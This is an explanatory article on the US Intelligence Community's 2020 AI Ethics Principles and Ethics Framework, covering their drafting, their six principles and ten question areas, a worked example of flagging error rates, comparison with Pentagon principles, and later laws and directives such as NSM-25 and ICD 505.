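# The US Intelligence Community's AI Ethics Principles and Framework

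## How the principles came to be written, 2019 to July 2020

The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* and the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* are two short documents on how US intelligence agencies should buy, build and use artificial intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, released both on 23 July 2020. The Principles are a list of six commitments, each a sentence or two long. The Ethics Framework is six pages long and consists mostly of questions for the people who work on an AI system or rely on its output. ODNI wrote both as guidance for staff, and neither changed any law or policy. ODNI's index page, *SI Ethics*, now gives their titles with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

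### The agencies and the rules they already had

The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of the US government's intelligence agencies and offices, each called an "IC element". Press reports in 2020 counted 17 elements; there are now 18. The CIA and ODNI are independent, but nearly all the others belong to a larger department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite imagery and maps, are both part of the Department of Defense. The State, Treasury, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments also have intelligence arms.

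This arrangement limits the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who sets priorities, draws up the main intelligence budget and issues common policy, while the head of each department still runs the agencies inside it. Some years later, in DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy*, ODNI official Michaela Mesquite listed the forms of common policy as directives, guidance, standards and memorandums. She said the directive has to come first and everything else depends on it. An Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) binds every element. In 2020 ODNI had no directive on AI, so the Principles and the Ethics Framework were not based on one.

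The agencies already had rules that applied to AI as to any other tool. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets out what each part of the Intelligence Community may do and restricts how it handles information about Americans. Ben Huebner, who later presented the Principles to the press, explained the order at a public event in May 2019, when he was the CIA's privacy and civil liberties officer. He said in Brookings' *A Conversation with the CIA’s Privacy and Civil Liberties Officer* (2019) that the order protects "U.S. persons", who include not only citizens but also lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and unincorporated associations whose members are substantially American. An agency may collect, keep or share information about U.S. persons only under rules that its director and the Attorney General have both approved.

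Those rules matter for AI because foreign data now arrives in bulk. Huebner's example was a foreign hacker's hard drive, which might hold gigabytes of files, some of them stolen from Americans. CIA officers can't sort every file on arrival, so they presume that such a dataset contains some U.S. person information. They limit who may see it, how long the agency keeps it and how analysts may search it. Huebner added that an advanced data science tool requires the same care as a typed search term.

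The other older rule is ICD 203, a 2015 directive that sets standards for intelligence analysis. It requires analysts to work "with objectivity and with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", a passage Federal News Network quoted when reporting on ODNI's plans. Analysts must also use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and consider information that conflicts with their view. The Ethics Framework builds on this directive, but quotes the sentence on objectivity with "risks" in place of "reasoning".

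### From a data strategy to a code of ethics

The ethics documents grew out of Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM), an ODNI programme whose main purpose was to get more AI into intelligence work. Managers across the agencies were already following the idea in September 2018, according to Nextgov's *3 Ways Intelligence Agencies Are Using AI* (2018). ODNI published a full strategy on 16 January 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). Its primary author was Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser, according to an event biography on BigMarker. Souleles also founded the AIM Innovation Hub, ODNI's centre for this work.

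ODNI based its case for the strategy on the volume of data. *The AIM Initiative* cited an estimate by the NGA's director that, if collection kept accelerating, the agency would need over 8 million imagery analysts by 2037 to process all its images. It mentioned civil liberties briefly, in a promise that ODNI would write its AI policies in consultation with lawyers and with civil liberties and privacy staff. In the same paragraph, ODNI promised a legal and policy effort to break down barriers to information sharing, so that it would not "inadvertently slow the pace of technological progress".

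The strategy contained a good deal of technical caution, much of which was presented as ethics in 2020. A program trained to recognise objects in ground-level photographs may fail on overhead images. A model that was accurate at first can become less so as data changes. Many models produce results without showing how they were reached, and a casual user can misread them. An adversary can fool an image classifier with very small changes to its input. All of these concerns reappear as questions in the Ethics Framework.

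Huebner had come to the problem of unexplained results through his work on privacy. At the 2019 Brookings event he said that the most accurate machine-learning tools were often the hardest to explain. He thought a company recommending coffee could accept that but the CIA could not. Paraphrasing colleagues in the agency's science and technology directorate, he said that an analytic (a program that sorts, scores or interprets data) is not ready to inform a decision if nobody can explain it. He had also tried to count the AI ethics efforts within the government and stopped at a dozen.

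The agencies were already using AI before they had a code. In Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (January 2020), Souleles described several of the systems, limiting himself to those he was free to discuss. The IC's Open Source Enterprise was using AI to follow news from around the world, and the NGA was using it to speed up warnings to ships about pirates and changes to charts. The NSA had trained a system on its own audit records to predict whether the agency would have to report an analyst's search of intercepted data. Souleles said this system was meant to help compliance officers work faster, not to replace them.

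### The Pentagon goes first

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five AI principles for the Department of Defense. On 4 March Huebner, who by then headed ODNI's Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency, told a conference of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association, that ODNI would soon publish its own principles. He expected no surprises in them. ODNI had worked closely with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and he saw "a lot of consensus".

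Federal News Network reported from the talk that the IC could not copy an existing framework because Huebner had found none, public or private, that dealt with its particular concerns. C4ISRNET quoted him making a narrower claim, that the Ethics Framework, a working guide to go with the principles, had no counterpart. This claim is probably more accurate, given what he had just said about consensus. The IC's own data scientists had pushed for the guide. They told him that they cared about the principles too, then asked, "What do you actually want us to do?"

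Huebner gave two reasons why agencies that had automated their work for decades needed to give AI special treatment. The first was that a machine-learning system can change as it takes in new data, without a human making the change. The IC's existing checks on privacy and accuracy assumed that an analytic stayed the same from one review to the next. This argument applies to systems that keep learning in use, but it has less force for the many models that stay fixed after training.

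His second reason also applies to fixed models. He was not very worried about custom-built AI used only for its intended purpose, which he thought the IC handled well. He expected trouble when a tool "works so well that someone steals it to do something else" without asking what data had gone into it and whether it would be as accurate in the new setting. He said that if a tool makes more errors with one population and an agency plans to use it in a region where that population is the majority, "we better know that".

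Souleles compared the same danger to "off-label use", the practice of prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. In Federal News Network's *Intelligence community laying foundation for AI data analysis*, he advised against using AI this way, and gave the example of a video system that had learned to watch checkpoints in the desert and shouldn't be expected to work in the jungle. In his view, all data has some bias because someone has to choose it, and analysts need to know where that bias makes a tool unreliable. Most public debate about AI bias is chiefly about unfair treatment of groups of people. Souleles's idea of bias is more practical, and the Ethics Framework accommodates both.

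### Approval and release

John Ratcliffe, a former Republican congressman from Texas, became DNI in late May 2020 and approved the documents soon afterwards. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* put his approval in June, which fits the date on the Ethics Framework. ODNI's press release of 23 July, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), says only that he had "recently approved" them. Huebner had announced the Principles almost three months before Ratcliffe took office, so Ratcliffe's part was probably to sign off on work that was well advanced. Ratcliffe said in the release that the documents would help guide "our mission leads and data scientists" as they applied the technology.

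ODNI credited the Ethics Framework to data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and "other key stakeholders". Huebner added lawyers to the list when he spoke to reporters, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. DefenseScoop later reported that Mesquite had played a leading role. Little else about the drafting is public. ODNI does not appear to have published an earlier draft, and in their reported remarks from 2020, its officials mentioned no consultation with outside experts or civil liberties groups before the release. The only partner Huebner named outside the IC was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

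The Pentagon left a fuller record than ODNI did. Its principles came at the end of a long process that began when Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a contract for AI to identify objects in military video. Breaking Defense noted that the principles had a supporting annex of some 80 pages. ODNI published nothing comparable, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what Huebner and Souleles chose to say about the reasoning behind the IC's text.

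On the day of the release, Huebner told reporters that the documents were meant to keep the use of AI within the limits that the American people had placed on the agencies. He also argued that the IC needed explainable AI more than anyone. Federal News Network reported him saying that if a Cabinet member asks an intelligence briefer how the agencies know something, the briefer can't reply that this is "kind of what the algorithm is telling us". Souleles said the same day that the agencies needed AI because they could not hire enough analysts to read the world's data, but that AI gives probable answers where older software gave fixed ones. Analysts would therefore have to understand how it could go wrong before they could stand behind its results.

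Both men's remarks rested on the claim that ethics and good intelligence work require the same things. Huebner said outright that the Principles would not diminish the IC's ability to do its job and would help it produce unbiased, objective intelligence. This is persuasive for accuracy and explainability, since a briefer whose answer is wrong or inexplicable has failed by any standard. It is less convincing for privacy, because a tool can be accurate, well documented and useful to a policymaker and still intrude on people who have done nothing to attract an agency's attention. The two aims then conflict, and the firm limits come from Executive Order 12333 and the statutes, which the Principles did not change.

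### Why the text was general, and what ODNI promised

Huebner attributed the broad wording to the structure of the IC. Esper had written for a single department, but ODNI needed a text that applied equally to 17 agencies with different legal authorities and missions. It therefore began with principles, moved on to practical questions, and would then turn to use cases showing how particular agencies applied them. Souleles instead cited the state of the technology, which he compared to a fast-moving train. "It is too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts," he said, as C4ISRNET (2020) reported. The differences among the agencies are permanent, and no revision of a common text could remove them, but Souleles's reason for broad wording weakens as the agencies gain experience with the technology.

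Souleles also thought that intelligence work needed a different text from the military's because it uses AI differently. A military system may have to identify incoming fire faster than a human can. Intelligence officers, he said in Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020), need results that policymakers can interpret and act on with their own judgement. A program can count the aircraft on a runway every day with high confidence, but it could not explain why there were fewer than the day before. That was a fair description of the systems of 2020, but it is now the most outdated part of his argument.

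A general text is hard to enforce, and reporters asked how ODNI would check that the agencies were following it. Huebner replied that the Ethics Framework encourages developers to record what a system is for, how it works, what data it uses, what its limits are and how it has changed. Lawyers, inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) and privacy and civil liberties officers could then use those records for oversight. As reported, his answer did not mention any inspection by ODNI itself or any consequence for an agency that ignored the Framework's questions.

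At the release, ODNI invited public comments through the website Intel.gov and said in *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC* that it was "eager" for feedback on how to expand and refine the framework. The text released that day was numbered 1.0 and labeled a "living document", and Huebner told reporters to expect further versions as the technology matured and the agencies learned more about its uses. He also said that the IC would look for use cases it could discuss in public, and gave voice-to-text software as an example of current work. An analyst using such a program might need to know which dialects its makers had tested it on, because accuracy in one region's speech may not carry over to another's. Huebner warned that much of the work would stay classified, and that ODNI could at most describe that work to the public "in general terms". The press reports of the call give no date for either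 the next version or the first use case.

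## What the six principles and the framework ask

ODNI wrote each of the six Principles as a promise by the whole Intelligence Community, using the words "we will." In a note at the end, it explained that the Principles add to the IC's general code of conduct, the Principles of Professional Ethics, and don't change any existing law, executive order or policy. They are norms that IC elements "should follow" when applying the rules they already have. The Principles therefore give agencies no new powers, don't excuse a breach of Executive Order 12333, and give people harmed by an agency's AI no new right to sue.

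### The six Principles

Under "Respect the Law and Act with Integrity", the agencies promise to comply fully with the law and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. They were already required to do this. They also promise to respect "human dignity, rights, and freedoms", which is broader because it is not limited to Americans. But ODNI did not define dignity or give an example of a use of AI that would violate it.

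The "Transparent and Accountable" principle has the most qualifications. The agencies promise "appropriate transparency" to the public and to their customers, meaning the officials who receive intelligence, but only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by law and policy". An agency could cite one of those bounds for almost any refusal to disclose. The agencies make a firmer promise on accountability, committing without any limiting phrase to develop and use mechanisms to identify who is responsible for AI and its outcomes.

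The principle "Objective and Equitable" is a single sentence, in which the agencies promise to "identify and mitigate bias" because they are committed to objective intelligence. Fairness to people appears only in the title. Mitigating bias is also a modest commitment, since an agency can do so and still leave much of the bias in place.

Under "Human-Centered Development and Use", human judgement should "temper" what the technology suggests, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties. This is weaker than a promise that a human will decide. The emphasis on constitutional rights mostly benefits Americans and people inside the United States, because US courts have generally not extended those rights to foreigners abroad, who are the IC's main targets.

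The remaining two principles are less contentious, since the agencies would want to follow them anyway. Under "Secure and Resilient," they will use best practices to make AI reliable and accurate and to reduce an adversary's chances of influencing it. Under "Informed by Science and Technology," they will keep up with research inside and outside government.

### Before anyone builds the system

ODNI addressed the Ethics Framework to everyone who might "procure, design, build, use, protect, consume, and manage" AI, so it covers the engineer who wrote a program as well as the analyst who only reads its output. Developers, users, lawyers, risk managers and privacy officers are supposed to work through the framework's questions together, with enough training to answer them. The questions fall under ten headings that roughly follow the life of a system.

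The questions under "Purpose" start with whether to use AI at all. Staff must ask what they are trying to achieve, whether AI is likely to achieve it, and whether they could use "other non-AI related methods" with lower risk. They then consider who benefits, who is at risk, and whether the likely harm outweighs the likely good. They also choose how to measure performance and ask what wrong results would do to the mission and to the "affected targets of the analysis", one of the text's few direct references to the people under scrutiny.

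The framework's next section is "Legal Obligations and Policy Considerations". Agencies often receive data under an authority, agreement or contract that limits its use, and staff have to find out whether those limits also apply to a model trained on the data. They should also check whether any "downstream applications" of the AI are legally barred from using the underlying data, and whether combining harmless datasets creates a new legal or classification problem.

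### The accountable human

Under "Human Judgment and Accountability" in the Ethics Framework, ODNI made the degree of human involvement depend on the assessed risk, because uses range from basic office tasks to highly sensitive analysis. The framework has no general rule that a human must approve what an AI system does. Staff ask at what points, "if any", the decision process requires a human. The wording is stricter where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties. In those cases, staff ask *how* the agency will ensure that an individual human is involved and accountable, which assumes that one will be.

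The accountable human is the named person who answers for an AI system and its outputs at a given stage. ODNI asks whether this person knows they hold the role, what qualifications they need, what they must know about the system to judge whether it is reliable, and how responsibility passes to someone else. An agency that can't answer these questions has an accountable human in name only. ODNI also asks how adding such a person might itself introduce bias, for instance if a reviewer tends to accept results that confirm an existing view.

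### Undesired bias and deliberate filtering

AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, pointed out that bias gets the longest explanation of the ten topics. The explanation is long because intelligence agencies introduce some bias on purpose. They choose data and design models to screen out irrelevant material, focus on particular foreign targets and minimise the collection and use of U.S. person information. Each of these is arguably a bias in the statistical sense, so an instruction to remove all bias would require agencies to remove some of the filters that protect Americans.

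ODNI tells staff to look for "undesired bias". It defines this as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties, including freedom from undue government intrusion on speech, religion, travel or privacy. Such bias can enter when an agency collects data, when people label the data, when developers choose a model, and when the agency trains users. Staff must ask whether the data represents the setting where they will use the tool, how the system avoids perpetuating past discrimination, and how much bias, "if any", they are willing to accept.

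The distinction is sensible, but an agency might deliberately select people for attention by nationality or travel pattern and describe that as focusing on its targets. ODNI defined undesired bias by its effects, so a deliberate filter that harmed innocent people should still count, though ODNI did not say so explicitly. It also asked agencies to mitigate undesired bias only as far as practicable without undermining the AI's "efficacy and utility". In a close case, the people who want the tool could argue that reducing the bias would make it less useful.

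### Testing, versions and records

Under "Testing Your AI", ODNI says that every system must be tested for accuracy before deployment, in an environment that controls for foreseeable risks. This is one of the framework's few uses of "must". ODNI set no pass mark and left the team to ask what level of performance it requires, given the purpose and the risks. For products from outside companies, the questions cover the supplier's assumptions and motives, what follows if the supplier says its method is proprietary, and the least an agency must know before it approves the product.

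"Accounting for Builds, Versions, and Evolutions" covers systems that change between reviews, a problem Huebner had raised in March 2020. An auditor should be able to tell which version was in use at any moment, which data it drew on and which outputs it produced. If an inspector general is investigating a year-old report, and the agency has since retrained the model without keeping a copy of the old one, the inspector can't test the system the analyst relied on.

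Under "Documentation", staff record what the AI is for, what it is not for, how it was designed and what its limits are. This addresses Huebner's other worry, about one team borrowing another's tool. If the first team wrote down that it had tested a speech program on only two dialects, the second can't easily say it didn't know.

"Transparency" in the Ethics Framework mostly means explaining results to users and overseers, and to the public "as appropriate". ODNI warned that AI can reach the expected outcome "despite using inappropriate criteria", so good test results alone aren't enough. Staff ask how they will mark outputs as coming from AI, how they verified them independently, and what they would tell a reader who asks "How do you know this?" They also ask whether they have explained that machine errors may differ from human ones. Otherwise, a reader who trusts a program that never gets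 tired may not expect it to fail on an easy case.

The last two headings apply after the system is in use. Under "Periodic Review", the team decides how often to check that the AI is still accurate and unbiased, and how much decline it will accept. "Stewardship and Accountability" requires that it be clear before deployment who will maintain, monitor, update and eventually retire the system. Its last question is who receives a complaint that the AI no longer meets the Framework, and whether that person has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" the AI.

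### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agency wants a tool to screen 1,000,000 intercepted messages, of which 100 matter. The tool finds 90% of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that matter | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

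Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. The tool still classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but a tool that flagged nothing would score 99.99%. This is why the choice of metric comes up so early in the Ethics Framework. ODNI named accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of important messages that the tool finds) as candidates. Here they are 99%, 0.9% and 90%, and a manager who hears only the accuracy figure will badly misjudge the tool.

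To answer honestly under "Purpose", the team would give all three figures and add that the tool misses 10 important messages. They would also record that the tool is useful, since a flagged message is about 89 times as likely to matter as one picked at random. At a minute per message, an analyst could read the flagged messages in about 168 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 for the whole set. The team would still need to compare the tool with a plain keyword search, which might do almost as well and would be easier to explain.

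How the flags may be used is more important. If an analyst reads each flagged message before anything else happens, most errors waste a minute of the analyst's time and intrude on the privacy of someone who did nothing to prompt it. If a flag alone puts the sender on a watch list, about 99 in 100 flags will do so by mistake. The documentation should therefore state that the tool sorts messages for reading and that a flag is not evidence against anyone. It should also name the accountable human who enforces that limit and explain how the agency will handle U.S. person information in the 9,999 irrelevant messages.

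The 1% average could hide undesired bias. Suppose a tenth of the messages are in a dialect that was rare in the training data, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of those messages. If it wrongly flags about 0.56% of the rest, the average is still 1%. But half the wrong flags fall on speakers of that dialect, and their irrelevant messages are about nine times as likely to be flagged. The team would find this only by measuring the groups separately, which the question about representative data should prompt it to do.

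Test data can also mislead if important messages are more common in it than in the traffic the tool will search. If the developers had tested the tool on messages from known suspects, of which one in 100 mattered, about 48% of its flags would have been right. With the same error rates, only 0.9% are right on the general traffic. An honest record would include how common important messages were in the test, and the next team to borrow the tool would have to recalculate the share of correct flags for its own messages.

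### The Pentagon's five principles

The Department of Defense (DOD) published five principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply in and out of combat. Since the NSA and the NGA are part of DOD, their staff had two sets of principles to follow. The two sets overlap a lot, as Huebner had said they would, and both cover human responsibility, bias, understandable methods and testing. DOD's principles contain nothing on privacy or civil liberties, which are prominent in the IC's. DOD also promised that its AI would have "explicit, well-defined uses", whereas the IC left this to the Framework's questions on documentation.

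The Pentagon also words its commitment on bias differently. It promised to minimise "unintended" bias, so the promise would not cover a harmful bias that someone had built in on purpose. The intelligence community's word, "undesired", is better because it allows objections to deliberate choices.

The biggest difference is the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which commits it to engineering systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate" those that behave in unintended ways. None of the six IC Principles includes an off switch. The nearest equivalent is the Framework's closing question about authority to stop the AI, which covers an official's powers but not whether the system has a working shutdown mechanism. An agency needs both the authority and the mechanism. The gap made some sense in 2020, when Souleles expected intelligence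 AI only to inform people's decisions.

Even the Pentagon's version is weaker than the one its advisers proposed. After 15 months of work, the Defense Innovation Board called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The final text omits the reference to humans. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said they had kept the "spirit and intent" of the original.

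The Pentagon adopted AI principles but did not fully staff the work of putting them into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, identified problems with collaboration and staffing in that work. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the responsible division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025.

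### Can questions bind anyone?

The Next Web (2020) criticised the Pentagon's principles for ambiguous language and for placing no restrictions on how the military could use AI in war. The same criticism applies more strongly to the Ethics Framework, which consists mostly of questions. The Framework prohibits no use of AI outright, and the tool in the example above breaks no rule in it, no matter how many of its flags are wrong. A team could answer every question badly and still say it had followed the guide. It could also decide that a question did not apply, which ODNI expressly allowed for "some of the concepts".

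Huebner told reporters that "the framework isn't a checklist," according to C4ISRNET, and described it as a tool that gave the agencies a consistent approach. On enforcement, he said the documentation would give overseers "the tools they'll need to conduct that oversight".

Overseers can't apply the prohibitions in the statutes and Executive Order 12333 to a system whose workings nobody wrote down. A record also makes excuses harder. If a team wrote in March that 99% of flags would be wrong, and an officer put someone under surveillance in June because of a flag alone, an inspector general can show that the agency knew the flags were unreliable. A single numerical threshold would have worked poorly, because a tool that is right 0.9% of the time may be fine for deciding what to read first but indefensible for choosing whom to detain.

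But ODNI could have required each team to set its own threshold before testing and to get a senior official's approval for missing it. Instead, it only asked what level the team required. More seriously, Huebner's reply depends on the records existing, and the 2020 documents created no duty to write the answers down or send them to anyone. A legal duty to follow the documents came only later. An inspector general who found no records in 2020 could have criticised the agency for ignoring good advice, but would have needed some other rule to call it a violation.

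ODNI published the Ethics Framework without a list of tasks for auditors to check, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that one was needed. The Pentagon's 2022 implementation plan had 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office, and EconoTimes reported from the GAO study that the Pentagon's own records listed 29 of them as unfinished in April 2026. That is a poor result, but an auditor could establish it because the plan listed the tasks. Breaking Defense expected internal legal review and classified inspector general assessments to be the main checks on secret systems. If so, the public would rarely learn whether anyone had answered the framework's questions.

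## From voluntary guide to legal requirement, 2022 to 2025

For almost two and a half years after the release of the Principles and the Ethics Framework, an agency could ignore them without breaking any rule. This began to change on 23 December 2022, when President Biden signed an annual defence act that named both documents in section 6702. That section now appears at 50 U.S.C. 3334m, under the title *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

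### Congress names the documents

Section 6702 requires the DNI to set policies for how the IC buys, builds and uses AI, and to keep them consistent with the Principles and the Ethics Framework "or any successor guidance". Congress wanted these policies to "accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI. It made ethics a condition of that expansion, as ODNI had in its 2019 strategy.

This duty falls only on the DNI and concerns only the DNI's policies, so an agency that deployed a tool without answering any of the framework's questions would not have breached it. The words "any successor guidance" keep the law from going out of date. But because Congress set no minimum for what a successor must contain, they also let a DNI replace the 2020 documents with weaker ones without returning to Congress.

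Section 6721 of the same act had a more immediate practical effect. It required inspectors general to audit the intelligence agencies' adoption of AI within two years, including how far it was consistent with the ethics guidance. Huebner had said in 2020 that overseers could use the framework's documentation.

The 2022 text set no deadline for the DNI's policies and gave little detail about their contents. In amendments of 22 December 2023, Congress gave the DNI one year to establish minimum policies. These had to specify when agencies should retrain or retire a model because of its performance, what documents an auditor should receive, and when to test a model against deliberate attack. They also had to cover performance targets in suppliers' contracts and the documentation of synthetic data (artificial data used to train a model).

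The Ethics Framework already covered many of these topics as questions. For example, ODNI had asked each team how much decline in accuracy it would accept, while Congress told the DNI to set the conditions for acting on a decline. Until the common policies arrived, the agencies had "drawn their own lines" while working under the 2020 Principles, The Washington Times (2024) reported in May 2024.

### NSM-25 and the 2024 Governance Framework

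The first detailed rules came from the White House. On 24 October 2024, Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which his successor has since rescinded. In it, Biden told national security agencies to adopt AI quickly and ordered a companion rulebook, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). This 2024 Governance Framework covered AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military and classified work.

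The Governance Framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Analysts could not circulate a report based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. The Ethics Framework had only asked staff how they would mark such output.

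Two of the prohibitions added little, since they barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people by race, religion and similar traits, which the law already forbade. Because the ban on tracking people used the word "solely", an agency could argue that it did not apply when it tracked someone partly for their political speech and partly for their travel.

A second group of uses, called "high-impact", covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, civil liberties, safety or similar interests. The White House listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty, job or immigration status. The hypothetical message-screening tool would probably have qualified if its flags alone put senders on a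 watch list. If analysts read each flagged message first, the agency could more easily have argued that the tool was not high-impact and that it was therefore only "encouraged" to follow the minimum practices.

For high-impact uses, those practices were mandatory. Before using the tool, the agency would have had to:

- assess its benefits and risks, and show that it suited the task better than alternatives such as a keyword search;
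- test it in a realistic context, which a sample of messages from known suspects would not have been;
- look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, where applicable;
- train its operators and guard against their relying on it too much;
- get an evaluation, where practicable, from someone who had not helped to develop it.

Under the 2024 rules, an agency needed a waiver to use an AI tool if the tool's benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if realistic testing did not confirm that it worked as intended. The Ethics Framework also included questions about alternatives, testing and risk, but it attached no consequence to unsatisfactory answers.

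Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, and only for a minimum practice, not a prohibited use. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. An official could still waive a practice for a poor reason, but the signed finding would record who had done it and why. Waivers lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to report each one to the president's national security adviser within three days, and the DNI had to publish the number of waivers across the IC each year.

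The Ethics Framework appears in a footnote, in a list of best practices that agencies were "encouraged" to draw on "as appropriate". The White House was still treating it as optional nearly two years after Congress had named it in law.

### When does using a model count as collecting information?

Neither document settled how Executive Order 12333 applied to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on billions of words of text, much of it about Americans. If buying a model counted as "collecting" all its training data, an agency would take on legal duties for text it had never seen.

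The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, which ODNI released in November 2024, lists the Principles among the texts that supplement the executive order's protections when AI is involved. The guidance covers three stages of using a model.

An agency "acquires" a model if it hosts or accesses the model in a way the general public cannot. Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data. That depends mainly on whether the agency can access the data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and whether it has the authority and intent to do so.

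An agency that modifies the model, either by training it further on information the agency has collected about Americans or by connecting it to a database of such information, must follow its Attorney General-approved guidelines for handling that information.

If a prompt returns information the agency does not already hold, the agency should presume it has collected that information once someone copies, saves, supplements or uses it. An analyst who asks a public chatbot about a named American has therefore probably collected information about a U.S. person if they paste the answer into a file, but probably not if they only read it, though the question still needs an authorised purpose.

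The rule on modification has drawn the most detailed criticism. Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argued in 2026 that it treats models as if they were databases. As Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy*, explains, training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and does not file away documents that someone could later look up or delete. Rules written for records then make little sense:

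- The Defense Department's guidelines generally limit the retention of unevaluated U.S. person information to five years. If an agency has to delete one document from the training data, there is no reliable way to remove its influence short of retraining the model.
- The guidelines restrict sharing to people who need the information. An agency can send a colleague one page of a file but can't send part of a model, so every user might need clearance for the whole training set.
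- Searches of unevaluated information need a written justification. If a prompt counts as a search of the training data, each prompt might need one too.

Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid in-house training. Agencies would then buy commercial models whose training data they can't inspect, or connect a model to a separate database, which is legally simpler but may work less well. Feldman proposes a safe harbour for models that an agency has shown do not reveal personal information and, in the longer run, a rule that distinguishes storing a document from learning from it.

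The technical point about deletion is sound. The prediction about agencies' behaviour is less certain, since Feldman does not name an agency that abandoned a project because of the guidance. Feldman's example of a model adapted for national security is Defense Llama, which Scale AI trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. Such material contains little about private individuals, so the rules on U.S. person information would rarely hinder its use. The guidance also applies the rules on searching, retention and sharing only "where applicable", which could excuse an agency from a rule that makes no sense for a model. Feldman considers this reading but argues that risk-averse lawyers are unlikely to adopt it.

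Privacy is another argument for the present rule. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. Feldman accepts this and lists safeguards, such as output filters and training methods that add noise, but concedes that none is perfect. A safe harbour based on outputs would depend on those safeguards still working after users find new ways to prompt the model. However, the government's lawyers called their text interim and promised to review it every six months, and Feldman found that no revision had been made public.

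### ICD 505 makes the ethics guidance binding

DNI Avril Haines signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and 26 days after Congress's deadline. It was the binding directive that ODNI had lacked in 2020. Section D.3.d requires IC elements to apply safeguards for privacy and civil liberties to their AI. "At a minimum", these must include "adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics, such as" the Ethics Framework and the Principles "or successor documents".

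That sentence made the two documents a direct obligation for the agencies. But Haines did not define adherence or require a form, a signature or a deadline, so a team could still discuss the framework's questions and write nothing down. Adherence to the Principles is easier to judge because they include specific commitments, such as identifying who is responsible for an AI system.

Other parts of the directive come closer to supplying the missing records. Each element must assess the impact of its AI in line with NSM-25 and the 2024 Governance Framework, and must audit its AI periodically. The IC's Chief AI Officer must designate a central registry where elements document every model. If the registry works as intended, a team that wants to borrow another agency's speech program can at least find out that it exists and what its makers recorded about it. The audits are a weaker check because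 each element audits itself at intervals it chooses.

ICD 505 also required the Chief AI Officer to build the 2024 prohibitions and minimum practices into a common risk framework for the IC. Elements can waive the minimum practices but must report each waiver within three days to the Chief AI Officer, who must make it available to ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. The waiver clause does not cover the ethics requirement in D.3.d.

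ICD 505 mostly does not apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge, if the agency uses it lawfully, without modifying it, and on the same terms as the public. Such tools are still subject to the common risk framework but not to D.3.d, so an analyst using a free public chatbot has no duty under the directive to follow the Ethics Framework. Haines also exempted testing products before purchase and AI that a parent department provides for non-intelligence work outside IC networks.

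The directive prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias", which is firmer than anything on bias in the 2020 documents. Elsewhere it uses the Pentagon's term, "unintended bias", which is narrower than the guidance the directive enforces. As a result, only the directive's reference to the ethics guidance covers bias that is deliberate and harmful but lawful.

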